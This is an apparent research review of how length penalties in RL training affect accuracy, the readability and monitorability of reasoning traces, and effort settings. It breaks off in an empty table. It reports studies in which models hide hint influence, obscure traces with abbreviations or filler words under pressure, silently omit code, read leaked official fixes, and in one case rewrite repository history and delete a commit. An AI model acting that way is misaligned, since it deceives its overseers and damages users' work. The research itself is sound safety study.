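With a flat penalty of γ = 0.00005 per token, four correct rollouts of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.81. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the 8,000-token rollout has an advantage of −0.21, so training makes this correct solution less likely. If the other three rollouts are wrong and score 0, the mean is 0.15 and the 8,000-token rollout has an advantage of +0.45. With three correct rollouts of 1,000, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens and one wrong one, the longest correct rollout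 still has a slightly negative advantage, −0.01.

When a length penalty discourages the longest of four correct solutions, as the developer intended, the update lowers the probability of everything in that rollout, which may include checking a result or trying a second method. Those habits are necessary on problems where a shorter solution fails.

*DRPO* identifies these negative advantages as the main reason that length rewards reduce accuracy. It instead compares correct rollouts only with each other and gives each one a positive weight proportional to exp((1 − L/C)/s), where L is the rollout's length, C is the maximum length and s controls how much brevity counts. With C = 16,000 and s = 1, the four rollouts above get 29%, 28%, 24% and 19% of the weight, so training encourages all of them. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote 77% fewer tokens and lost 1.1% in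 performance, while the closest competing method cut tokens by 68% and lost 4.3%.

Peng and colleagues separate accuracy from length differently, by computing an advantage for each and subtracting the length advantage from the accuracy advantage. The length advantage compares a correct rollout only with the other correct ones, and they multiply it by the pass rate. Wrong rollouts get no length advantage. When all four rollouts are correct, the longest is still penalized, because the accuracy advantages are all zero and only the length advantage remains.

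The method changes more in groups that mix correct and wrong answers. Peng and colleagues object that wrong answers, which score zero, pull down the group's average, so correct answers are penalized for their length against an artificially short baseline. Without a penalty, the lone correct rollout above would have an advantage of +0.75. The flat length penalty cuts that to +0.45, even though the model found no shorter solution. The objection is weaker for standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, so a lone correct rollout among four gets +1.73 whatever its positive score.

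In experiments by Peng and colleagues, DeepScaleR-1.5B averaged 68.3% across four mathematics benchmarks after GRPO training with a flat penalty, and 72.2% with the decoupled method. Average response lengths were close, at 2,981 and 3,095 tokens. With the flat penalty, accuracy fell most on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, from 86.9% before training to 77.2%, as responses shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224. The researchers had expected the flat penalty to reduce accuracy on hard problems.

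### Why a tiny penalty can have a large effect

The division by the standard deviation may explain that surprising loss. When every rollout in a group is correct, length is the only thing that distinguishes their scores. With a flat price, the advantage becomes

A_i = −(L_i − mean(L)) / std(L)

and γ has disappeared. The 8,000-token rollout gets −1.59 at γ = 0.00005, and it would still get −1.59 if γ were a thousand times smaller. Groups like this are most common on easy problems, so that is where a supposedly gentle penalty can press hardest.

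Arora and Zanette found the same problem with their own penalty. If the scores of correct answers are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer gets an advantage of √3 whatever α is. When they normalized advantages by the standard deviation, length fell rapidly and accuracy fell with it, so they leave out that step, as do Zhuang and colleagues.

Xiang and colleagues set ALP's penalty coefficient, β, to 0.0000001, so 10,000 extra tokens on an always-solved problem cost at most 0.001 in reward. It is hard to explain how such a small penalty could halve token use unless normalization magnified it. If their version of GRPO normalized in the standard way, the adjustment for difficulty would also vanish on problems with no correct rollout. The scores on those problems are −βL/K, and dividing by their standard deviation removes both β and K, which leaves the same pressure to be brief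 as on the easiest problems. The Nanbeige formula avoids this because its penalty is zero when the pass rate is zero.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, studied how such training can collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO, giving correct answers a bonus for brevity, and varied β, the weight of a separate length term for wrong answers. On MATH-500, accuracy and average length after 1,200 steps were:

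| Run | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| β = 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| β = 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| β = 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| β = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that penalizing the length of wrong answers makes collapse almost inevitable, even at the smallest weight. The mechanism is plausible, since a group of wrong answers that differ only in length gives GRPO nothing else to compare. But the evidence is thin. All three runs with the penalty collapsed, as did one of the two runs without it. The paper's formula for the penalty, −β(1 − L/L_max), also gives longer wrong answers a higher score, while its explanation assumes a penalty that grows with length.

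The second run with β = 0 is more informative because it collapsed even though wrong answers had no length term, so rewarding short correct answers can be enough to cause collapse. Even the "stable" run lost 3.4 points in its last 200 steps. Lee and colleagues' remedy adjusts the budget as correct answers get shorter and weakens the bonus when accuracy drops. It cut tokens on MATH-500 by 62%, with accuracy close to the original model's.

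### When a model stops thinking altogether

Models that can choose to skip reasoning can stop reasoning altogether, even without an explicit length penalty. In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) taught a vision-language model to begin each response with a token that selects either thinking or a direct answer. When they then trained it with plain GRPO on questions about documents, the model soon answered every question directly, however complex.

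Wang and colleagues attribute the model's shift to answering without thinking to GRPO's length bias. GRPO weights the first token of a correct 10-token answer 50 times as heavily as the first token of a correct 500-token answer with the same advantage. But it also penalizes each token of a short wrong answer more heavily, so the bias should favor direct answers only where they usually succeed, as they do on simple questions such as which department issued a memo. Once no rollout includes thinking, GRPO can't compare direct answers with ones that use thinking, and the model is unlikely to start thinking again.

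A variant that rewarded the model for committing to one mode from the start also ended with 0% thinking. On ChartQA, a benchmark of fairly easy questions about charts, it scored 87.8%, against 89.1% for the full method. On the harder OCR-Reasoning benchmark, it scored 18.7%, against 26.5% for the full method, and did worse than before reinforcement learning. A developer who looked only at the easy benchmark could mistake this collapse for efficiency.

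The full method trains the opening token separately, rewarding uncertainty between the modes early in training and firm choices later. The resulting model thought on 24% of ChartQA questions and 62% of OCR-Reasoning questions. Other developers have had the same problem. AutoThink, which is described in *ExpThink*, balances rewards across each batch so that the model keeps using both modes early in training. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) adjusts the advantages and the effect of length on updates.

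### Does a penalty get in the way of learning?

A length penalty could be especially harmful to a model that hasn't yet learned to reason, because it could discourage long attempts before they start to succeed. Some designs therefore switch the penalty off until the model is accurate. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) found less discouraging results in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained three small models with several penalties at different strengths. One of the models, Qwen3-4B-Base, had no previous reasoning training. Its best run with ALP scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 using about 6,600 tokens, while its run without a penalty scored 19.5% using more than 12,000.

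A length penalty of the right strength can apparently help a model early in its training. The comparison somewhat favors the penalty, because it sets the best of several penalized runs against a single unpenalized run, on a competition with only 30 problems. For Qwen3-1.7B, the unpenalized run matched or slightly beat the best penalized one.

In many of the settings studied, accuracy rose with average length up to an intermediate value, then leveled off or fell. This pattern appeared on mathematics and programming tasks and, for the most closely studied model, with three kinds of penalty.

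Nohara and colleagues also found that the answer a model gave most often to a problem kept getting more accurate as responses grew, even at lengths where the accuracy of single answers had stopped improving. Longer reasoning also made individual answers vary more around this most common one. A developer who can sample many answers and take a vote should therefore accept longer reasoning than one who uses a single answer. For an agent that deletes a file or sends a message on its first attempt, the relevant length is the one at which single answers are most accurate.

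### What a budget costs on long computations

Zhuang and colleagues varied the budget while keeping the price beyond it fixed. Their models answer directly if they are at least 90% confident and otherwise reason for up to 4,096 tokens. The researchers tested them on held-out examples similar to the training data, and on DecisionPivot, which has pairs of cases that differ in one decisive detail. A model must get both cases right to score. Results for the model with 4 billion parameters were:

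| Training | Average tokens, held-out | Held-out accuracy | DecisionPivot pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,140 | 74.4% | 60.4% |
| Budget of 512 | 511 | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Budget of 2,048 | 677 | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| Budget of 3,072 | 722 | 74.8% | 59.9% |
| No penalty | 1,186 | 74.5% | 61.7% |

Held-out accuracy barely changed across budgets, so a developer using only that test would have chosen the smallest budget to save the most tokens. On DecisionPivot, which requires more computation, the smallest budget lowered the score by 7.5 points.

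Even the larger budgets lowered accuracy on long computations. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on cases where the model had previously used fewer than 512 tokens, but fell by 5.9 points on cases where it had used 2,048 to 4,095. Raising the budget to 3,072 reduced that loss to 4.2 points.

The penalty was more clearly worthwhile for the model with 9 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, it finished only 45.9% of its held-out traces within the limit, and many of the others got stuck in repetitive loops. Training with a budget of 3,072 tokens raised the share that finished to 93.9%, cut average length from 2,494 tokens to 868, and improved its DecisionPivot score from 53.3% to 59.9%. A penalty can therefore improve accuracy when much of the extra text is useless, but the developer has to know whether a model's long traces contain repetition or useful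 reasoning.

### Shortcuts outside mathematics

Length penalties also shorten responses on tasks where they weren't applied during training. *Correct, Concise and Complete* found shorter responses on science, programming and long-document tasks after training on mathematics alone, with minimal loss of accuracy. However, average scores don't always reflect changes in how a model works.

In 2026, two researchers looked for such changes in Qwen3-4B in an experiment mainly about the honesty of reasoning traces. They used Arora and Zanette's penalty with α = 0.4, trained for 100 steps on 2,400 mathematics problems of the same kind, and did not normalize the advantages. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up in a rough check with one attempt per problem.

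They then gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with a single misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. Before training, the model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training, that fell to 84%. In half of the wrong attempts, the model had checked paragraph by paragraph, which took far fewer tokens, and reported no errors.

The model settled on this method at the start of its trace, so the penalty had changed its plan rather than just trimmed words from the old one. When the researchers prompted it to think step by step, it went back to checking each word. Training had evidently left the model able to use the careful method but less likely to use it unprompted.

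The sample was small, with about 100 attempts per model, and the drop is roughly 2.3 standard errors. Every attempt used the same text. The baseline was the model before any reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the mathematics training.

Researchers found a different shortcut in a coding test. Each task was to move one method out of a class, turn it into a standalone function, and return the complete revised code. A more heavily penalized version of the model did much worse on two of the tasks because it often stopped just before where the old method had been and left out the rest of the class, where no methods needed editing. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method did need a change, the model's performance recovered fully.

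The researchers saw this as a mild form of laziness that respected the essence of the task. That seems generous, since a user who pastes the result over the original file would lose the missing methods. But the model's omissions did depend on whether the remaining code needed work, which is better than cutting its output at a fixed length.

They also found that penalized models refused requests about fraud and deception more tersely but complied about as often. On 100 ordinary chat requests, they found no obvious difference from a model trained without the penalty in invented facts, confusion, tone or the amount of information. They judged none of the side effects critically bad, though they tested only small models and did not manage to cut responses below about 15% of their original length.

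## What length penalties do to the readability of reasoning

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example skips its last test run. If its trace includes the sentence "this edit only changes a comment, so I won't rerun the tests", the engineer can judge whether that was sensible. But the sentence uses tokens and doesn't help the agent finish the task, so a length penalty encourages the agent to omit it. Without it, the engineer can see that the tests didn't run, but not whether the agent considered the risk.

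Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can tell from a reasoning trace what drove a model's answer or action. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues point out that this depends on the monitor as well as the trace, since a monitor that doesn't know French can't understand a candid trace in French. They name length penalties as one reason to expect monitorability to decline. Experiments have found declines, no change and improvements, partly because they measure different things.

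### The hint test

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the answer changes to D, the researcher checks whether the model wrote in its reasoning trace that the hint influenced the answer. The usual score is the share of switched answers for which it did. The method is popular because the researcher knows one thing that influenced the answer, which is rarely true of ordinary traces.

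The researcher can't be sure whether the hint caused any single answer, though. Guan, Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that picks D 25% of the time by guessing. With the hint, it follows the professor 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D 85% of the time. The hint caused 80 of every 85 D answers, but the researcher sees only the rise from 25% to 85%. If the hint never pushes the model away from D, she can conclude that it caused at least 60 of every 85.

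Their metric therefore gives a monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least that minimum share, about 71% here. In this example, a monitor could miss a quarter of the answers that the hint caused and still get full marks. They multiply sensitivity by specificity, the share of uninfluenced answers that the monitor correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

A monitor with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity scores 0.72. One that tosses a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

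A trace that leaves out the hint may still accurately reflect part of the reasoning. In tests of three small models, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that when a hint switched a model's answer, the trace failed to acknowledge the hint at least 80% of the time. They then took traces that a model had written after seeing the professor's hint but that never mentioned it, and attached them to the same questions without the hint. The traces still made the hinted answer more likely, so they carried some of the hint's influence even though an auditor would have found no mention of the professor in them.

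One trace is also a small sample of what a model might disclose. When Zaman and Srivastava sampled 16 traces at a time, a Gemma model acknowledged the professor in at least one of them nearly 90% of the time, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Repeated sampling made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the answer. These figures are rough, because the language model that judged the traces had only 36% precision and 31% recall against human labels.

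### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The spelling and refactoring experiments described earlier come from *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a write-up by Luc Feron and a coauthor. Their main result was that length penalties made traces more open about hints. They say Arora and Zanette had found the opposite with the same kind of penalty.

Arora and Zanette searched traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", while Feron and a coauthor had a language model check whether the trace used the hint as a reason for the answer. The word search would count a trace that says "the professor thinks it's D, but I should work this out myself", but the language model check would not.

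The number of traces that mention a hint and the number that openly rely on it can move in opposite directions. Suppose 100 answers switch to the one the hint suggests. Before training, 60 of the traces mention the hint, and 20 of those openly rely on it. After training, 45 mention it, and 30 of those openly rely on it. A length penalty could cause this shift by removing remarks about the hint that play no part in the argument.

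Feron and the coauthor checked this on Arora and Zanette's own trained models. When they counted mentions, their results fell within the 95% confidence interval of the original results for all but one model. When they counted reliance, the rate rose as the penalty got stronger, so the choice of models can't explain this disagreement. Moving the hint between the start, middle and end of the prompt also changed the rate of mentions considerably. Feron and the coauthor mostly put the hint in the middle, where it changed the most answers, but had to try other positions to reproduce the earlier numbers.

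They also trained two models, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and tested them on 5,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Admissions of reliance increased with stronger penalties and more training. The increase was roughly proportional to how much the penalty had shortened the model's reasoning on a separate set of math problems.

One explanation is that shorter traces were already more open before training, and the penalty just made the model write more of them. To test this, the researchers took the original Qwen model's rate of admitting reliance at each trace length and calculated what its overall rate would have been if its traces had been as short as the trained model's. If the actual rate rose from 20% to 40%, for example, and this calculation gave 28%, length could account for 8 of the 20 points. For the most heavily penalized model, length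 left about 59% of the rise unexplained. The researchers didn't find the cause of that portion, and they caution that the calculation doesn't prove that length caused the rest.

The rate covers only answers that switched to the hint, so it could also rise if training changed which answers switch. Comparing traces on questions where both models switched would help rule this out. In a second test, which is less exposed to this problem, the researchers asked the models directly whether the hint had been a significant input, phrasing the question both ways so that a habit of answering "yes" wouldn't help. The penalized model's answers acknowledged the hint's influence more often than the original's, even when both models were given the same trace from the original model.

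Another 2026 experiment had the opposite result. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B were trained with calibrated length penalties, and monitors detected less in their traces than in those of a control trained without a penalty, at similar accuracy. Qwen3-4B was used in experiments with both results, so model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The strength of the penalty could matter, but Feron and the coauthor cut responses to as little as 15% of their original length and saw no reversal in the range they tested. They suspect that even shorter traces would produce one. An empty trace can't contain an admission, and in all their models admissions were most common at intermediate lengths.

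### Can a reader predict what the model will do?

A reader may also want to know how the model would behave in a similar case. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* and ran a hint-style test on the same models. They trained three open models on competition mathematics in three ways: with a token cap, with a target length stated in the prompt, and with a reward for rollouts that were shorter than others for the same problem.

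In the prediction test, other language models saw a question and the trained model's answer, then guessed its answer to a related question. They did this with and without the trace. The score is

(accuracy with trace − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the trace raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, so the score is 30%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues call this a measure of faithfulness. Of the 15 combinations of model and training they tried, 11 scored significantly lower than the original model. Some of the results were:

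| Model and training | Change in trace length | Score before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, target length | About −70% | 38.4% → about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward for being shorter than the group | −75% | 32.7% → 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for being shorter than the group | −65% | 29.8% → 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, token cap | −42% | No reduction |
| Olmo3-7B, token cap | −29% | No reduction |

Missing words explain only part of the losses. The trained models also gave less consistent answers when asked the same question several times, and no trace can help a reader predict an answer that changes from one attempt to the next. Across the 15 combinations, the change in score correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency, but only at 0.46 with the change in length.

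The worst case was a task asking whether a patient had diabetes. The original Olmo model answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a target length, it answered yes about half the time for prediabetic patients and a quarter of the time for those with normal glucose. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level. The score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. A doctor reading one of these traces would see a clear explanation, with no sign that the next attempt might give the opposite answer.

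As in the spelling experiment, the baseline was the model before any reinforcement learning, so the mathematics training itself may have caused some of the inconsistency.

The same models did much better on monitorability. The researchers gave them clues about what a user wanted to hear, or added a sentence to a medical question claiming that most colleagues favored a particular wrong answer. A monitor then read the trace for signs of influence. The trained models acknowledged the influence about as often as the originals did, except when training had shortened their traces drastically. Where monitorability fell, the drop depended on how much shorter the traces were than the original model's. Absolute length didn't predict monitorability well, and a model with longer traces than another could still be much harder to monitor.

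### When the working no longer fits

A model can admit in one sentence that a user's preference mattered, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that other explanations need far more room, and a complex diagnosis may take thousands of tokens. A framework proposed in 2026 uses a similar idea to predict when training will make traces harder to monitor.

The framework separates rewards for the final output from rewards for the text of the trace. An output reward encourages whatever computation gets the task done. A trace reward, such as a length penalty, encourages certain kinds of text. The two can be related in three ways:

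- They are aligned if text that earns the trace reward also helps the model get the output right, as when the trace reward favors sound reasoning steps.
- They are orthogonal if the model can earn the trace reward and still describe its computation openly. A model rewarded for writing in capital letters can announce in capitals that it is about to cheat.
- They conflict if no text that scores well on the trace reward can describe the computation that the output requires.

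The researchers tested this on a task in which a model follows a sequence of coin flips and reports the final state, while a monitor looks for reasoning about coins. A strong length penalty conflicted with the need to track the state along the way, and the model began using abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. In this task and another about inserting a backdoor into code, conflicting rewards made monitorability collapse, while aligned and orthogonal rewards left it high. Conflicting rewards were also harder to train on, which may explain why some earlier attempts to induce hidden reasoning failed.

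The framework helps explain the hint results. "The professor says D" is a very short argument, and a model that openly relies on it can skip hundreds of tokens of its own work. A length penalty is therefore compatible with an open admission and may even favor it. In the coin task, by contrast, the words the monitor needs are the same ones that use up the token budget. A developer who tests a penalized model only with hints could miss this kind of harm.

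But the framework mainly concerns computation that the model has to write down. A model can follow a hint, or skip part of a job, without any written reasoning. In the refactoring experiment, a language model that read the penalized model's traces couldn't detect the missing methods, and the decision to do less work never appeared in the text. For someone trying to find out how much effort an agent made, this finding outweighs the reassuring results on hints, although it comes from just two coding tasks.

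### More thinking at run time and longer limits in training

Longer reasoning traces are generally easier to monitor, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarizes the work of Guan, Wang and colleagues. Their 13 evaluations include hint-style tests, mathematics and physics problems that can be solved in only a few ways, and tasks where misbehavior leaves clear evidence. For example, a model that passes the tests on an impossible coding problem must have cheated. Monitorability tended to rise when they ran the same model at higher effort. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the traces did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers.

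This doesn't show what a length penalty would do, because the weights stayed the same while the effort setting changed. A more direct sign of the danger comes from a training run in which the team deliberately rewarded a model for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. The traces first became drastically shorter, which was apparently the easiest way to make them unreadable and accounted for most of the drop in monitorability. Later, some consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel".

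Training with more room to think can have the opposite effect. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same mathematics problems under three token caps. Its g-mean² scores, mostly from hint tests, were:

| Token cap in training | Mathematics | Programming | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
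| 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The longest cap gave slightly better task performance and the worst monitorability. Xiong and colleagues suggest that it encouraged diffuse, redundant reasoning. The finding is compatible with OpenAI's result, since giving a trained model more time differs from changing which solutions training rewards. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from one small model and all the averages are low for a scale on which tossing a coin would score 0.25.

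Xiong and colleagues also found that, across their training runs, models with higher monitorability attended more to the prompt while writing, and their answers tended to attend less to the reasoning. This is a reason to be careful with hint tests in general, because a model could score well by repeating what was in the prompt while its answer depended little on the reasoning.

### Paying for readable reasoning

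A developer who wants readable traces can also deploy a different model. OpenAI trained a series of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning, and compared them at equal capability. A small model at high effort was generally easier to monitor than a large one at low effort. Larger models do more computation for each token, so they may need to write out less of their reasoning.

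OpenAI calls the downside of this swap a monitorability tax. The smaller model needs more compute to reach the same capability, and using that compute to raise the large model's effort instead would give slightly better results. The comparison leaves out how long users would have to wait. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and programming, close to what the models had trained on, so the tax could be larger on unfamiliar work.

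It may be more efficient to ask for an explanation only when someone needs one. OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, and showed the monitor the new reasoning as well. This improved monitorability, especially when the first attempt had used low effort. Showing the monitor only the follow-up answers helped less, because the models revealed more in their reasoning about the question than in their answers to the user.

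## How effort settings, prompts and context change effort

The same trained model may reason for a hundred tokens or for tens of thousands, depending on its effort setting and the text in its context. Under the stopping rule, an agent that weighs the benefit of thinking against the resources it uses should think longer when more depends on the answer. It shouldn't think less because someone has pasted a Shakespeare play above the question. Researchers have tested both predictions, and the models they tested mostly didn't behave as predicted.

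### What an effort setting does

Sun and colleagues report that developers build effort settings in different ways. OpenAI trained its open-weight GPT-OSS models to follow effort keywords in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties and context windows, then taught DeepSeek V4 to imitate them. During reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines Lab gave its Inkling model a numerical effort value and penalized it for each token. Inkling's setting is the closest of these to λ in the value-of-computation model.

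"High" effort may mean very different things on different models. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), moving from medium to high effort made GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning traces about six times as long. Average length changed by a factor of at most 2.7 on Inkling and 1.5 on DeepSeek V4 Pro across all their effort settings.

The setting can also affect whether a model reasons at all. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 18 dilemmas, each 40 times per effort level, and asked it to pick one of two options. Out of 720 runs at each level, the model used reasoning tokens in none at low effort, only 24 at high effort and about a fifth at the highest level.

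### What more effort buys

Sun and colleagues compared effort levels on eight models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Two of their benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA-Diamond, consist of single questions, and each model attempted each question several times. The other two test agents, with 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 repairs to real software from SWE-Bench Pro. Each agent tried each task once per effort level.

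More effort usually raised average accuracy. On AIME, GPT-5.6-luna went from 75.7% at low effort to 96.7% at `xhigh`, the highest level tested for that model. The gains shrink near the top. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gained only 0.3 points on GPQA-Diamond from the final increase in effort. The paper also finds that the kind of task predicts the benefit better than its difficulty does. Reasoning tokens help a lot when each step depends on the one before, as in competition mathematics, and help little when the model mainly needs to recall a fact.

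Averages also hide tasks that a model solved at a lower effort level but failed at a higher one. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from `high` to `xhigh` on Terminal-Bench, it solved five tasks it had previously failed but failed eight it had previously solved.

Much of this could be luck. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks at either effort level, it will on average solve 16 at the lower level but fail them at the higher one, and do the reverse on another 16. Sun and colleagues checked this on another benchmark, with four runs per task at each level, and found losses at about the rate expected from chance. The result therefore doesn't show that extra thinking harms particular tasks, but a customer who pays for more effort on one run may still get a failure where a cheaper run would have succeeded.

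The extra cost is much more certain. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at `xhigh`, partly because runs grew from 14.7 model calls to 28.4. An agent that followed the stopping rule would finish an easy task quickly even with a low penalty on tokens, because further thought would soon stop improving the result. Sun and colleagues found that effort acted more like a fixed multiplier on computation.

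### Checking and looking up answers

Higher effort can also make agents check their work more. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest effort levels, it averaged 6.6 verification steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. More checking doesn't always lead to a better result. GLM-5.2 passed one task at lower effort. At maximum effort, it checked its work more but also rewrote a repository's history and deleted a commit (a saved version of the code) that it was supposed to preserve.

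Some agents used the extra effort to find the official fix. The standard SWE-Bench Pro environment accidentally includes the repository's later history, which can contain that fix. GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at `xhigh`. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted internet access. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained between its lowest and highest reasoning levels in each environment.

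| Model | Gain, original environment | Gain, corrected environment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | +45.5 | +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | +15.9 | +11.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | +15.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.0 | −6.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | +4.5 | −11.4 |
| Inkling | +47.7 | +29.5 |
| Kimi K3 | +27.3 | +15.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +25.0 | +18.2 |

The gain from effort shrank for all eight models. One task is worth 2.3 points here, so small differences mean little, and the benchmark counts any run costing more than $5 as a failure, which makes high-effort runs more likely to fail. Even so, a good part of the apparent benefit of thinking harder on this benchmark probably came from finding the official fix. Searching the history is a sensible use of effort if the engineer only wants the bug fixed, but it misleads her if she is trying to learn how well the agent can program.

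### Why buyers can't judge what they bought

Sun and colleagues argue that effort is a credence good, which means a customer can't easily tell, even after buying it, how much she needed. To find out whether a task needed high effort, she would have to run it again at low effort, probably several times because single runs vary, and she would already have paid for the high-effort run.

Many providers also hide the reasoning while charging for it. Sun and colleagues want providers to make these charges verifiable and to specify what each effort level controls. An accurate token count would solve only part of the problem, because a provider can bill accurately for reasoning that the task didn't need.

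The bill also excludes the time a user spends waiting. Sun and colleagues valued that time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, and assumed that the user does nothing else while the agent generates text. With waiting time included, the $1.24 task costs her $4.62. The difference mostly disappears for a job that runs overnight.

Sun and colleagues tested whether agents could choose their own effort level. They showed models each task description and asked for the lowest level that would be enough. The models' choices were no more consistently useful than levels picked at random.

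They had more success with what they call naïve laddering, which means running the task at the lowest effort level, checking the result, and retrying at the highest level only if it failed. Compared with always using the highest level, the median saving across models was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA-Diamond and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%, but four of the eight models became more expensive.

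A simple calculation shows when laddering saves money. Suppose a low-effort run costs c, a high-effort run costs h, and low effort solves a share s of tasks. If costs don't vary by task, laddering costs c + (1 − s)h on average, which is less than h when

c/h < s

If low effort costs a quarter as much as high effort, laddering pays once low effort solves more than a quarter of the tasks.

The improvement in success is less impressive than it looks. Sun and colleagues reconstructed laddering from runs they already had, and counted a task as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort run passed. By that rule laddering can't do worse than high effort alone. A fairer comparison gives every policy a second attempt, which they did with the four-run benchmark. For GPT-5.6-sol:

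| First attempt → retry after failure | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low → low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Low → `xhigh` | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| `xhigh` → `xhigh` | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Laddering gets most of the benefit of two high-effort attempts for less than two-thirds of the price. But it needs a reliable check that the agent can't game. It also assumes that a failed first attempt does no damage, which is true of a test run in a container but not if the agent deletes a folder.

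### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The dispute over Claude Code shows that effort is hard to judge, even for the company that sells it. After Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium on March 4, some users suspected that it was saving computing power for a stronger model. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reports that Anthropic denied this, and mentions another theory, that users had got used to a tool that once seemed magical. Without a record of the same task at both settings, an individual user had no good way to tell which explanation was right.

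In its April postmortem, Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping changes. At first, it could not reproduce the problems through its staff's own use or its evaluations. It restored the higher default effort level on April 7 because users said they would rather start with more intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

In the third change, on April 16, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. On one evaluation in a broader set run later, the line made both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 do 3% worse, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

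The instruction limited what Claude wrote to the user and didn't mention its reasoning. Anthropic doesn't explain why it hurt coding. The short notes between tool calls may have helped Claude code, since it can build on anything it has written down. Claude may also have taken the request for brevity as a request for less effort. A developer who only wants less text to read can therefore get worse work.

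The remaining change was the bug that discarded earlier reasoning. It made the agent forgetful and repetitive in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage limits faster, because the system could no longer reuse its saved processing of the conversation.

### Points on an exam

A user's prompt often contains information about stakes, such as which of several jobs matters most. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use this information by giving them exams. Each exam had one token budget and 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with visible point values. The prompt told the model to maximize its total score. The model could skip questions, answer them in any order or return to them later. The seven models were two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, three Qwen3 models and two versions of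 DeepSeek V4.

Fan and colleagues divided each trace by question and counted the tokens each question received. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between a question's token count and its position, difficulty and point value. They held difficulty fixed when measuring the correlation with position, and vice versa. They assigned the point values randomly, from 1 to 15.

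| Correlation of effort with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
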